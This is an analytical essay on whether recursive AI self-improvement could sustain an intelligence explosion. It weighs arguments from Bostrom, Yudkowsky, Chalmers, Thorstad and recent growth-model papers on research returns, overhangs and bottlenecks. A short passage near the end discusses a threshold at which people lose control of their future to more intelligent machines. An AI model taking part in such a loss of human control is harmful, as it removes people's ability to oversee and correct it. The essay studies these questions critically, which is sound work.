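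Bostrom also accepts that no transition this large has ever happened within a few years (p. 65). The Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions took from decades to millennia. There might also be no warning. Engineers who had emulated an insect's brain could make a decent guess at how hard it would be to emulate a human one, but he sees no equivalent milestone on the way to AI (p. 68). He is more confident that some kind of takeoff will happen, because superintelligence seems technically feasible to him. If no takeoff ever came, he thinks the likely cause would be an intervening event such as an existential catastrophe.

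Bostrom relies mainly on the feedback to argue that the conditions will hold between the crossover and superintelligence. Chalmers and Yudkowsky say more about why the returns might last.

### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers claims that a gain in intelligence brings a matching gain in the ability to design intelligent systems, and he calls this the "proportionality thesis." In a 2012 passage that Yudkowsky quotes, Chalmers describes the thesis as the key issue and limits it to systems of a certain class.

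Suppose people build a machine 10 percent more intelligent than themselves. If the thesis holds, that machine can design systems 10 percent more intelligent than any that people could design, so its successor is 21 percent above the human level, the next is 33 percent above it, and the 73rd generation is a thousand times as intelligent as people. If each gain instead produced a gain only half as large in the next design, the steps would be 10 percent, 5 percent, 2.5 percent and so on, and intelligence would level off about 21 percent above the human level.

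The thesis doesn't specify how long each generation takes. If every generation took a year, the thousandfold gain would take 73 years. If each machine worked faster in proportion to its intelligence, the same 73 generations would take 11 years. Ord calls the time for one pass around the loop the "generation time" and considers it neglected. He shows that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero.

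If the thesis is true, gains would continue, unlike those from an overhang, because it applies at every level of intelligence within its class of systems. But it assumes that returns do not fall at higher levels, which is the point in dispute. Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average person gives no evidence about those levels. The class would also have to extend to strong superintelligence.

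### Returns on reinvestment

Yudkowsky uses the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in a Chicago rackets court in 1942, to illustrate the problem. The reaction depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. The reaction dies away if k is below 1, and the number of neutrons grows exponentially if k is above 1. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes.

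Output grew that slowly only because 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out late, as fission products decayed. Without that delay, the same k would have doubled output every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky uses the example to separate the size of the return from the speed of reinvestment, and says he doesn't mean it as an argument by analogy.

He then sketches three outcomes for AI:

- **Fizzle.** Returns grow only with the logarithm of the work, so a million units of work yield a gain of about 14, and reinvesting those 14 adds almost nothing.
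- **Combustion.** AI behaves like the world economy, which has reinvested its gains for decades and grown roughly exponentially.
- **Explosion.** Returns are well above 1 and the AI can reinvest them quickly.

Yudkowsky expects an AI to begin with improvements that it can use at once, such as better code or rented computing power, and to leave chip factories until later. An investment that returns 0.1 percent an hour compounds to more than 6,000-fold in a year, far more than one that returns a hundredfold over the same period. He thinks that by the time the quick improvements run out, the AI would be clever enough to design much faster hardware. Single gains could in this way become a lasting process if each were large enough to put the next within reach.

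Yudkowsky's main historical evidence is human evolution. If intelligence had steeply diminishing returns, each improvement in our ancestors' brains should have taken natural selection much longer than the one before. He sees no sign of this, since the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Evolution produced these gains by selecting among random mutations, without foresight and without itself becoming more intelligent. He infers that intelligence rose in proportion to the total optimization evolution had applied, or somewhat faster.

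He then asks what would happen if the mind itself supplied the optimization, an operation he calls "folding in" the curve. Some algebra shows what follows. Let W be the total optimization applied so far, and let intelligence, I, equal W^p. Evolution adds to W at a steady rate, but a self-improving mind adds to it at a rate equal to I, so

dI/dt = p × I^(2 − 1/p)

If p is 1, the growth exponent is 1 and growth is exponential. If p is 1.5, the exponent is 1.33 and growth is hyperbolic. If p is 0.5, doubling intelligence takes four times the total work and growth is linear. Yudkowsky interprets the fossils as evidence that p is 1 or a little above, which is enough for self-improvement to continue without slowing.

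He therefore expects a self-improving AI either to get stuck, because its improvements are too small to matter, or to start growing rapidly. Slow, steady self-improvement should be rare, since any mind improving that way would be moving towards the faster part of the curve. An individual design might still need centuries to get there, but he argues that civilisation would keep trying new projects until it found one that grew faster.

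The fossil evidence is weaker than the algebraic argument. Yudkowsky calls his comparison of the species "incredibly oversimplified", though he reports that a longer analysis reaches roughly the same conclusion. Selection for intelligence probably intensified during human evolution, and stronger selection could have kept intelligence growing at a steady pace even as further gains became harder. He also considers that part of humans' advantage over chimpanzees may have come from a one-time gain, the ability to accumulate knowledge. He accepts that the difficulty of engineering intelligence almost certainly follows a different curve from the difficulty of evolving it.

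The record also stops at the human level, where the takeoff begins. Yudkowsky extends the curve upwards by arguing that nothing known about intelligence would make it suddenly harder to improve just past that point. He thinks human brains look far from optimal, since most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, and people program computers with brains that evolved to make bows and arrows. This is a good reason to expect considerable room for improvement above the human level, but it doesn't show how the difficulty of further improvement changes as a system uses up that room.

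### Millions of artificial researchers

The most recent version of the case is about labour and appears in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, which Alan Chan, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and 17 others published in September 2026. They concentrate on software because developers can put an improved AI system to work on research almost immediately, while better hardware has to be manufactured first.

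Chan and colleagues start by estimating how many researchers existing computers could replace. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, and Chan and colleagues count that many tokens as one researcher's working day. Dividing the two figures gives 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction, they put the range at 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of people employed by frontier companies. They assume that AI with the skill of an expert researcher would need no more computing power to run than today's systems.

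This is a hardware overhang in Bostrom's sense, since the computers already exist and lack only software good enough to do the work. The overhang alone would produce a one-time gain. According to the argument, further gains would follow because these researchers would make AI more efficient, so the same computers could run still more of them. At full automation, even the current rate of efficiency improvement would expand the workforce a hundredfold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow by that much.

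Whether this growth would outrun diminishing returns depends on two numbers in the paper's model:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Under full automation E is proportional to A, so the growth exponent is 1 + λ − β, and progress accelerates if λ is greater than β. The paper writes this condition as r = λ/β > 1. Its estimates come from work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central values of r for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9.

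Averaging across the three areas gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76 percent as long as the last. Software improvements alone currently double training efficiency about every four and a half months. Chan and colleagues calculate that, starting from that pace, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months. They leave out any immediate jump from the arrival of the automated workforce, which would shorten the time.

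The calculation assumes that r stays at its estimated level while software quality rises about 370-fold, the increase needed for progress to become ten times as fast. The 17 months this takes would bring only as much progress as a little over three years at the present pace. Most of the explosive growth comes later, and on the same formula software quality becomes infinite about two months after the tenfold mark. The paper claims that acceleration would continue for as long as r stayed above 1, but it doesn't predict that software quality would actually become infinite.

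The λ value of 1.40 is also surprising. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, although the paper warns that extra researchers may duplicate one another's work. But the unusual λ matters less than the ratio r. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, the tenfold mark would come after about 23 months instead of 17.

That ratio is very uncertain. The 90 percent intervals for the three areas run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, so in two of them the data are compatible with progress that slows down after full automation. The estimates also come from a period when computing power was growing rapidly. Some of the gains attributed to research may have depended on that growth, in which case r would be lower with a fixed stock of computers. Other errors could make the estimates too low. Most of them leave out improvements made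 after a model's main training. They also rest on the assumption that researchers are interchangeable, although a genius may do work that no number of mediocre researchers could.

It is also unclear whether A should measure how efficiently AI runs or how efficiently it is trained. Running AI more efficiently directly increases the number of artificial researchers. More efficient training makes them more capable, but Chan and colleagues call it "potentially questionable" to assume that this increases the effective workforce in the same proportion. Existing estimates of r use training efficiency, and nobody knows whether the returns to running efficiency are similar.

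Other obstacles could stop the process even if r were high. Experiments need computing power, and Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds mixed evidence on whether a limited supply would be an obstacle. Some tasks may resist automation, but there are no data on which ones or how much they would hold back the rest. Training runs can take three months or more. The paper argues that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so both might get steadily faster as AI improves. Chan and colleagues accept that such workarounds may exist but say it is unclear how much they can help.

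They conclude that the existing evidence is consistent with a "coherent pathway" to an explosion, but that current systems have not yet raised research productivity enough to start one. Their models have another limitation that more data from today's laboratories might not remove. Economists have tested them against growth of a few percent a year, but an intelligence explosion would involve growth many times faster.

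## The case that the conditions will not last

Earlier sceptics usually denied either that machines would soon match people or that "general intelligence" is definite enough to apply to a machine. Thorstad accepts both claims for the sake of argument and disputes only the assumptions about growth. He argues against what he calls the singularity hypothesis, the claim that self-improving machines will become more intelligent at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and humanity's future depends on them.

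Because that gap is so large, the decisive assumption is that growth will be sustained. Even if AI is improving exponentially or hyperbolically today, defenders have to show that the high rate would continue while intelligence rose by many orders of magnitude. Thorstad offers world population as a warning. It once seemed to be on a curve that would reach infinity in 2026, but the United Nations projects that it will level off at less than three times its 1975 total.

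Under *Summary*, a condensed version of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter questioned why growth has to be sustained, writing that a few days of explosive growth would be enough. The reply, apparently from Thorstad himself, was that a short acceleration gives something like the growth of population between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but no break in history. The two seem to be addressing different points. Growth that is fast enough can go very far in a few days, and Thorstad's argument depends on growth slowing before machines get far beyond people, however many months that takes.

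### Where the burden of proof lies

Thorstad calls the hypothesis extraordinary, meaning that it starts with a low probability and needs strong evidence. He thinks its defenders must do more than show that such growth is physically possible, that nothing we know rules it out, or that a few considerations support it. His other reasons also put the burden of proof on the defenders, without proving that an explosion can't happen.

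Thorstad called the growth assumptions "implausible" in his working paper of November 2022 and "undersupported" in the abstract of the published version. In the body of the published paper, he makes a stronger claim, that it should be uncontroversial that the hypothesis is false. Reasons for shifting the burden of proof are not enough to support that claim.

How low the starting probability should be depends on which past cases resemble this one. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* argues that no recursive process in the planet's history has spiralled completely out of control, because each one reached some limit. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because if such a process had sterilised the Earth, nobody would be here to count it. A recursive process can also go a long way before it reaches a limit, as life did when it covered the planet.

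A commenter under *Summary* argues from economic history for a much higher prior. David Roodman's work suggests that economic growth has been hyperbolic over the very long run, and the commenter doesn't think it extraordinary to suppose that such an old pattern will roughly continue. If it did, a large rise in machine intelligence would be an unsurprising part of it. But population growth was a large part of that pattern, and it has already slowed.

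The online reading group that worked through Bostrom's book in 2014 proposed a better test, which is to count the occasions when people had equally good reasons to expect effort to rise sharply and difficulty to fall, and see how often explosive change followed. The lack of precedent should weigh heavily if such expectations have often been disappointed, but very little if this is the first such occasion.

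In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argues from AI's track record. Sixty years after Good's paper, he writes, no system had shown sustained and autonomous self-improvement, and experiments that attempted it made modest gains over one or two cycles before levelling off. But both sides would expect that result from machines below the human level, where Bostrom's takeoff has not yet started. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), describes the automation of AI research by AI as having only just begun.

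A low prior therefore seems right for growth through many orders of magnitude, since no past case comes close to it, but it is harder to defend for a shorter burst. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes the point that an event with such large effects deserves discussion even if it is very unlikely. That is a reason to study the subject, but it has no bearing on how likely the event is.

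### Harder ideas, slow steps and physical limits

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond where nobody puts the fish back. People first catch the fish that live in the shallows and bite at anything, and the rest take longer to catch because they live deeper and are shrewder. Economists have found this pattern in drugs, farming and computer chips, where each advance has required more and more research.

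Artificial researchers might escape part of the problem, because human scientists have to spend ever longer learning what others already know, and machines are good at storing large amounts of knowledge. But the easy discoveries will be gone for machines too, so Thorstad expects them to face the same falling returns. Even a mild effect becomes severe over many doublings. If each doubling of intelligence takes 25 percent more effort than the one before, the tenth doubling, which completes a thousandfold gain, takes about seven times as much effort as the first. The thirtieth, which completes a billionfold gain, takes nearly 650 times as much.

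However, research effort would grow too. In a blog post about the paper, Thorstad wrote that the pace must steadily slow if each doubling is harder than the last, even when AI does all the research. A commenter under *Summary* points out that this is wrong and that the paper avoids the mistake. If the system's research effort doubles each time its intelligence does, the tenth doubling in the example requires seven times as much effort as the first but gets 512 times as much, so it takes about 1.5 percent as long. Harder ideas slow the process only when difficulty grows faster than effort, and we can't learn whether it would from a list of fields where ideas got harder.

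Thorstad also argues that a fast and sustained explosion requires engineers or machines to overcome every major bottleneck, because if nine-tenths of a process speeds up, the remaining tenth still limits the speed of the whole. He doubts that they could, for two reasons. Computer scientists have worked on search algorithms and neural networks for a very long time, and the best versions may already be close to the best possible. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power supplies, and nobody could make all of these thousands of times as efficient overnight.

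This argument is persuasive about hardware, but its claim about software fits the record badly. According to Genewein and colleagues, the computing power required to match a leading image-recognition system of 2012 has fallen about threefold a year, and one estimate for modern AI models is about sixfold a year. Progress at that rate would be surprising if software had little room left to improve, though it doesn't show how much room remains.

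Thorstad also exaggerates what a bottleneck does. In his main discussion he argues that a single bottleneck is enough to slow growth, but in his summary he claims that it would halt growth. A step that nobody can shorten sets a minimum time for each round of improvement, but it doesn't limit how much each round achieves. If every round took three months and doubled intelligence, a thousandfold gain would take two and a half years. Growth would be exponential rather than hyperbolic, and it would still be a moderate takeoff by Bostrom's definition.

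Physical limits could halt an intelligence explosion. Thorstad's example is Moore's law, which most forecasters he cites expect to end this decade if it hasn't ended already. Packing more transistors into the same area puts more energy through it, which makes circuits overheat. A new semiconductor plant costs billions of dollars. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and as they shrink further, quantum effects start to interfere with them. He infers that any route to better AI will eventually meet similar obstacles, and that growth will slow even if engineers find ways around some of them.

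Bostrom and Ord also accept that there are limits. The disagreement is about how far away they are, and Moore's law is weak evidence about that. A limit on the size of a transistor doesn't limit how many chips a company can buy or how well its programs use them. Genewein and colleagues report that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold each year for the past decade, due more to higher spending than to better chips. Spending can't keep rising at that rate, so hardware growth may well slow.

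These limits need not fall at the human level, though. Unlike a brain, a data centre doesn't have to fit inside a skull or run on food, which is a reason to expect that AI can go somewhat beyond human ability, though we can't infer how far. Genewein and colleagues themselves expect an S-shaped curve, in which friction slows growth long before the formula reaches infinity, but they say nobody knows where the friction would begin for automated AI research.

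Sceptics can also predict a slowdown too early. Theodore Modis, whom Thorstad cites on the danger of extrapolating rapid growth, once fitted an S-curve to the growth of complexity in the universe. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), the fit implied that this growth should have peaked around 1990.

### Whether intelligence keeps pace with computing power

Thorstad's most distinctive argument is that intelligence rises much more slowly than the things engineers have been improving. He relies on a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues covering five tasks, which were chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each, people applied exponentially more computing power over the years, but performance improved only linearly. Chess and Go programs, for example, gained Elo points at a steady rate. If intelligence behaves the same way, computing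 power would have to grow faster than exponentially for intelligence to grow exponentially.

Thorstad supports this with a calculation about chips. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many. Anyone who thinks intelligence grows in proportion to hardware has to say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent in fifty years, which he thinks many readers may find implausible. Anyone who accepts it also has to accept that chips delivered a thousandfold gain in intelligence every 20 years or so, which makes it hard to argue that another such gain must produce a machine with godlike powers.

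Thorstad's dilemma is a good one, but the evidence from games and forecasting is weaker, because the scales produce much of the pattern. Elo ratings are logarithmic by design. A player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score ten times as much as the opponent, and a player rated 800 points above can expect to score a hundred times as much. If a program gains 400 points a decade, its rating rises linearly while its odds against a fixed opponent rise exponentially. Similarly, small errors in the starting measurements of a weather forecast grow roughly exponentially, so each extra day of accurate forecasting requires precision to rise by about the same factor. *AGI Safety Literature Review* lists this dependence on scale among Toby Walsh's arguments against a singularity, but it is equally a problem for Thorstad.

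Tests with a maximum score can mislead even more, because gains have to shrink as scores approach the maximum. El Louadi compares annual spending on AI research, which by his figures rises from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, with yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The gains shrank from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, which he takes as a sign of diminishing returns. But halving a model's errors adds ten points if it starts at 80 percent and only five if it starts at 90.

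Thorstad anticipates objections to his measures and invites critics to supply others that rise exponentially. One candidate is the price developers charge for AI that reaches a fixed benchmark score. Genewein and colleagues cite two studies of this price, one finding that it fell between fivefold and tenfold a year and the other about thirteenfold. Price competition accounts for part of the fall, and a lower price doesn't mean greater intelligence, but price may be what matters for the feedback loop. The commenter who cited Roodman thinks the best arguments for an explosion don't depend on measuring intelligence at all. If investment in AI research made a year of researcher-quality work cheap enough fast enough, the total amount of research could grow hyperbolically, and intelligence would probably rise with it on any measure.

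That reply assumes that doubling computing power roughly doubles the amount of research done. *Rebooting the singularity* (Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, 2025), which answers Thorstad and other recent sceptics, assumes this by default. In a discussion of the draft, a commenter objected that giving a model twice as long to think doesn't make its answers twice as good, and that identical copies bring no new ideas or training. Kirk-Giannini replied that copies of an imaginary researcher, Ava, could work on different problems and retrain in different fields, whereas a company that keeps hiring people has to settle for less and less able ones. The commenter accepted that a few Avas would be worth roughly as much as a few researchers, but expected a company staffed entirely by Avas to share her blind spots.

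The two sides reach different answers because Thompson's evidence is mainly about improving the quality of results, while the case for an explosion of labour depends on doing more work in parallel. In chess, a thousand copies of a program can win a thousand games at once, but none of them plays any better than a single copy would. Some research benefits from more copies in the same way, because many experiments can run side by side. Other problems need one better idea, which more copies may not find.

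Even if ability rose only with the logarithm of computing power, it could still accelerate. Suppose that each doubling of computing power adds one point of ability, that research effort is proportional to ability, and that every doubling takes the same effort. A system at 20 points would get its next doubling in half the time it took at 10 points, so its ability would grow exponentially. This would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially, as Thorstad warns, but in this example the feedback would produce that growth. The assumption that every doubling takes the same effort is weak, and Thorstad's evidence that ideas become harder to find counts against it.

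### Thorstad's audit of Bostrom

Thorstad goes through the details in Bostrom's chapter and puts each one into one of three classes.

| Bostrom's reason or assumption | Thorstad's verdict |
|---|---|
| Programmers could quickly improve the first brain emulation | Plausible but over-interpreted |
| An AI could absorb far more text | Plausible but over-interpreted |
| An AI could run on more or better hardware | Plausible but over-interpreted |
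| One missing software insight could produce a leap | Restates the core hope |
| General reasoning could overtake specialised methods | Restates the core hope |
| Capacity has doubled every 18 months under constant effort | Misreads history |

His conclusion about brain emulation is hard to dispute. He agrees that the first improvements might come quickly, and Bostrom himself expected returns to diminish later.

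He is less convincing about text. He writes that the Library of Congress is already part of humanity's collective knowledge and has taken us only as far as we are now, so there is no reason to think a machine would become superintelligent by absorbing it. But nobody has read more than a small fraction of it, and one mind that held all of it might connect findings that no two specialists had ever compared. Language models are better evidence for his conclusion, because training on a large part of what people have written did not by itself make them superintelligent.

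On hardware, he cites the slow rise of performance with computing power and the expected end of Moore's law. Neither has much to do with Bostrom's hardware overhang, which consists of computers that already exist. His conclusion still holds for a simpler reason: the supply of computers available to buy eventually runs out.

The idea of a missing insight does seem to restate the hope. Bostrom has no evidence that AI is one idea away from a leap, and the recent history of algorithms suggests otherwise. Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the efficiency gains to many small changes, with few breakthroughs as large as the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

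Thorstad is too harsh on Bostrom's argument about general reasoning. He describes an AI that uses its general ability to improve itself, but in Bostrom's example the engineers can do all the work, and the system starts improving visibly once its general part overtakes its specialised part. Bostrom therefore does give a mechanism. However, he names no real system in that position, so Thorstad can reasonably ask for evidence.

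Thorstad believes he has covered every detailed suggestion in Bostrom's chapter, but he leaves out the comparison between the village idiot and Einstein. Including it would not have helped Bostrom much, because the comparison stops at Einstein. A more serious omission is that Thorstad tests the reasons for expecting low recalcitrance one by one but does not test Bostrom's reasons for expecting people to put in more effort before the crossover. This matters because Bostrom did not think a fast takeoff required low recalcitrance.

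Hyperbolic growth in Bostrom's scenario depends on his assumption that capacity doubles every 18 months under roughly constant effort. He says this roughly matches Moore's law combined with advances in software. Thorstad objects that this misreads history, because effort was not constant (doubling chip capacity took eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971) and intelligence did not double along with the chips. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising, in which case Bostrom's model would not produce even exponential growth.

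The chip figures don't support this by themselves. Thorstad defines recalcitrance as the effort required for one more unit, while the figures show an eighteenfold rise in the effort required for a doubling. At one doubling every two years, engineers added about three million times as many transistors to a chip in 2014 as in 1971. They used eighteen times the effort, so the effort per added transistor fell by a factor of about 165,000.

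In Bostrom's scenario, recalcitrance is inversely proportional to capacity, which gives a growth exponent of 2 when effort is proportional to capacity. In the chip figures, recalcitrance falls with roughly the 0.8 power of capacity, which gives an exponent of about 1.8, so growth would still be hyperbolic.

So Thorstad's objection depends on his other claim, that intelligence grows more slowly than hardware capacity. If each doubling of capacity adds one fixed unit of intelligence, then each unit takes as much effort as a doubling, so recalcitrance did rise eighteenfold and Bostrom's scenario loses its historical support. If useful research instead grows in proportion to capacity, the scenario keeps most of that support. Thorstad's correction also omits advances in software, which Bostrom mentions in the same sentence as Moore's law.

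### Local evidence on both sides

Thorstad argues that Chalmers, in comparing Turing with an average person, samples only one early point on the curve and also confuses intelligence with skill at design. Thorstad thinks many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent systems.

Chalmers allows for this by noting that the argument would work just as well with another ability in place of intelligence. Thorstad replies that the example fails even if it concerns only design ability, because the machines Turing designed may not have been able to design anything. Turing's achievements also suggest that the gap between him and an average person was very large rather than small.

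Defenders of the hypothesis could reply that Thorstad's evidence is local too. People did the research on chips, crops, drugs and chess programs, so none of these cases shows how returns behave above the human level of intelligence. Falling returns are still the more reasonable guess, because Thorstad has many more data points than Chalmers, spread over decades and several fields, but neither of them has data from above that level.

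### Overhangs that developers have already used

Members of the 2014 reading group raised a different objection to Bostrom's one-time gains. One asked why a machine that could read at enormous speed would reach human-level intelligence before it had read most of the internet, since it would presumably have done so while learning to read. Similarly, if extra computers were cheap and useful, the developers would already be using them. In general, people exploit any helpful resource that doesn't require human-level intelligence to use, so few such resources would remain unused by the time a machine reached that level.

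This has largely proved true for text. Developers trained language models on the internet from the start, and the models had wide knowledge long before they could reason reliably.

Another participant replied that the order makes no difference, because a machine with superhuman speed and knowledge will surpass any person as soon as the quality of its thinking reaches the human level. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the overhang could cause a fast takeoff. Bostrom's human baseline measures overall ability, so a machine that knows far more than anyone will reach it while it still reasons less well than a person. Its reading makes the takeoff start earlier, but the same reading can't then make the takeoff faster.

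Developers have used up only part of the hardware overhang. They have plainly not held back on hardware for training, so there will be no human-level program that runs on an ordinary PC while the world's data centres are available to run it. But some resources become valuable only when a machine is good enough to use them. A million copies of a system would add a great deal to research once the system could do independent research, but little before then. The estimate by Chan and colleagues of 2 million to 200 million artificial researchers in effect measures this remaining overhang.

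One member of the reading group pointed out that such a jump in the ability to use resources would itself need explaining. If AI takes over research one task at a time, developers will switch computers to each task as it becomes worthwhile, and most of the overhang will be used up before AI can do the last task. The whole overhang would remain only if AI could do almost no research until it could do nearly all of it.

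AI could also produce a continuing supply of new training data. Genewein and colleagues think developers may overcome a shortage of good text fairly smoothly by training AI on data from its own activity, in simulations and in the real world. This would be more useful to a sustained explosion than any fixed collection of text. But they offer it as a possibility, and it would have to keep working at levels of capability where no person could check the results.

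### How much growth would be enough

Some defenders answer Thorstad by defending a weaker claim. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson separate a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one, and argue that the weak version has far better support and is nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also defend the strong version, with evidence from machine learning and a new model of growth. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* argues in its abstract that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but that recursive self-improvement might credibly change AI's capabilities quickly enough to matter for safety.

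Thorstad has heard this kind of answer before. The description of Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, a podcast interview recorded in October 2025, includes the complaint that people backpedal to weaker versions of the hypothesis when challenged. The complaint is fair as a point about the original hypothesis, since a defender who gives up on machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people has conceded what Thorstad set out to show. But the weaker claim may still be true, and most of his objections don't apply to it. He says himself that diminishing returns may pose no severe threat to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge.

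His paper has a better answer to the claim that the weak version is nearly as worrying. Slower progress would give rival projects time to compete and people time to respond. Less powerful machines might also be unable to do the harm described in the original argument, so its defenders would have to show in detail how such machines could cause a catastrophe.

The commenter who wanted only a few days of growth puts the threshold lower still. For this commenter, the break in history comes when people stop being the most intelligent agents and lose control of their future, and what follows can't be predicted. If that is the right threshold, a machine need only get somewhat past the human level, and growth hardly has to be sustained at all. But being more intelligent than any individual doesn't by itself give a machine control over 8 billion people and their institutions. It would be much safer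 to conclude that people would lose control to Bostrom's strong superintelligence, which is far beyond humanity's combined ability.

The computing cost of AI could also fall by a few orders of magnitude without an intelligence explosion. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms together cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a million in five years and less than a thousand dollars in ten, even if AI contributed nothing to its own improvement. This would make existing abilities very widely available, but it would not by itself produce a machine as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above mice.

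## The view that measured returns to research decide the question

Research can speed up even as its problems get harder, as long as researchers improve faster than the difficulty grows. Bostrom expects low recalcitrance and Thorstad expects falling returns, but neither measures the ratio of these two rates. A group of economists and forecasters, several of them at the research organisations Epoch AI, METR and Forethought, therefore treat the dispute as being about the size of that ratio. They estimate it from records of how fast AI software has improved and how much research the improvement took.

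### The growth law

Most of this work adapts a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain the growth of whole economies. Applied to AI software, it is the law that Chan and colleagues use:

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × L^λ

Here S is software efficiency and L is research labour. As before, β is how quickly research gets harder and λ is how much extra labour helps. With a fixed team, software efficiency grows every year by the same percentage if β is 0 and by the same absolute amount if β is 1. If λ is 0.5, a lab needs four times as many researchers to double its pace.

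With a fixed number of human researchers, the growth exponent is 1 − β, so the percentage growth rate falls whenever β is above zero. When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, L rises with S and the exponent becomes

g = 1 + λ − β

so growth accelerates when the ratio r = λ/β is above 1. The ratio has a fairly simple meaning: it is the number of times that efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. If r is 2, doubling all the research ever done makes the software four times as efficient.

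Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling after full automation takes six months. If β is 0.8, then r is 1.25 and each doubling takes 13 percent less time than the one before. If β is 1.25, then r is 0.8 and each doubling takes 19 percent longer.

| β | r | Growth exponent | Time for a thousandfold gain | Time for a millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.2 | 2.9 years | 3.6 years |
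| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 years | 10 years |
| 1.25 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 12.3 years | 82 years |

Artificial researchers are still useful when r is below 1. With β at 1.25, they would achieve the thousandfold gain in about 12 years, while a human workforce that never grew would take about 2,100. But r matters more the further the software has to improve. The slowest case takes about four times as long as the fastest to reach a thousandfold gain, and more than twenty times as long to reach a millionfold gain. Ho and Whitfill (2025) note in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that r mainly determines what happens in the long run, and that the first months after automation may look quite different.

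### What falling research productivity implies

The eighteenfold rise in chip research that Thorstad cites comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors. They divide an industry's rate of progress by the amount of research behind it and call the result research productivity. For chips, it fell to an eighteenth of its 1971 level by 2014.

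Sceptics are right to cite this as evidence that β is above zero. If the chip industry had stopped hiring in 1971, its progress would have slowed. But the condition for acceleration depends on r, which was surprisingly high at roughly 5, since the transistor count doubled about 21 times in those 43 years while research effort doubled about four times.

A value of r for transistors doesn't simply carry over to AI. The value would be lower if intelligence were the output and rose as slowly as Thorstad thinks. But research productivity falls whenever β is positive, whether r is 5 or 0.5.

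### The effort behind a steady trend

To estimate r, a researcher needs to know how fast research effort grew as well as how fast the technology improved. Suppose two companies' software doubles in efficiency every year. If the first company's research effort stays the same, its research isn't getting harder at all. If the second company's effort also doubles every year, its r is only 1, even though its efficiency chart is identical to the first company's.

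Bostrom's falling-recalcitrance scenario relies on such a chart. In the growth law, his assumption of constant human effort means that β is 0. If human effort had been growing, some of the improvement would have come from the extra effort, and β would be higher.

The table below shows his scenario recalculated for different histories of effort. Each case assumes an 18-month doubling time before the crossover and a λ of 1. After the crossover, human effort stays constant while the AI's effort grows with its capacity.

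| Human effort before the crossover | r | Growth exponent once AI does most of the work | Time for a thousandfold gain after the crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (Bostrom's assumption) | Infinite | 2 | 18 months |
| Doubles every 7.7 years | 5.2 | 1.8 | 23 months |
| Doubles every 3 years | 2 | 1.5 | 39 months |
| Doubles every 18 months | 1 | 1 | 13.5 years |
| Doubles every year | 0.67 | 0.5 | 129 years |

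Research effort that doubled every 7.7 years would match the ratio in the chip record and add only five months to Bostrom's figure. So his assumption is false for chips, but the resulting error is small. It would be far more misleading for today's AI companies, whose research inputs have roughly tripled every year. Much of their progress may come from growth in staff and computers that no company could sustain for long.

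### Estimates for AI software

In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho surveyed methods for fitting such laws to data, with software as one of their cases. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, their work and later estimates both indicate that past progress in software and AI algorithms would not have accelerated without other feedback loops, which means β is above zero in software too.

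The two exponents are hard to measure separately. If efficiency and effort both grow at steady rates, the data determine only the ratio between λ and β. Fast progress from a small workforce could mean that extra researchers help a great deal or that ideas are not getting much harder to find. Still, the ratio is enough to determine whether progress would accelerate under full automation. How strongly it would accelerate depends on the difference between the exponents, which can't be calculated from steady trends.

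Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied the method to AI in the paper Forethought published in March 2025. They compared the speed of software progress in several areas of machine learning and computer science with the growth of research effort, measured by the number of human researchers in the field. One of their sources, an OpenAI study of image recognition, found that the computing power needed to run a leading system at a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 18 between 2012 and 2017, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. Research effort would have had to double faster than that for r to be below 1 in that field.

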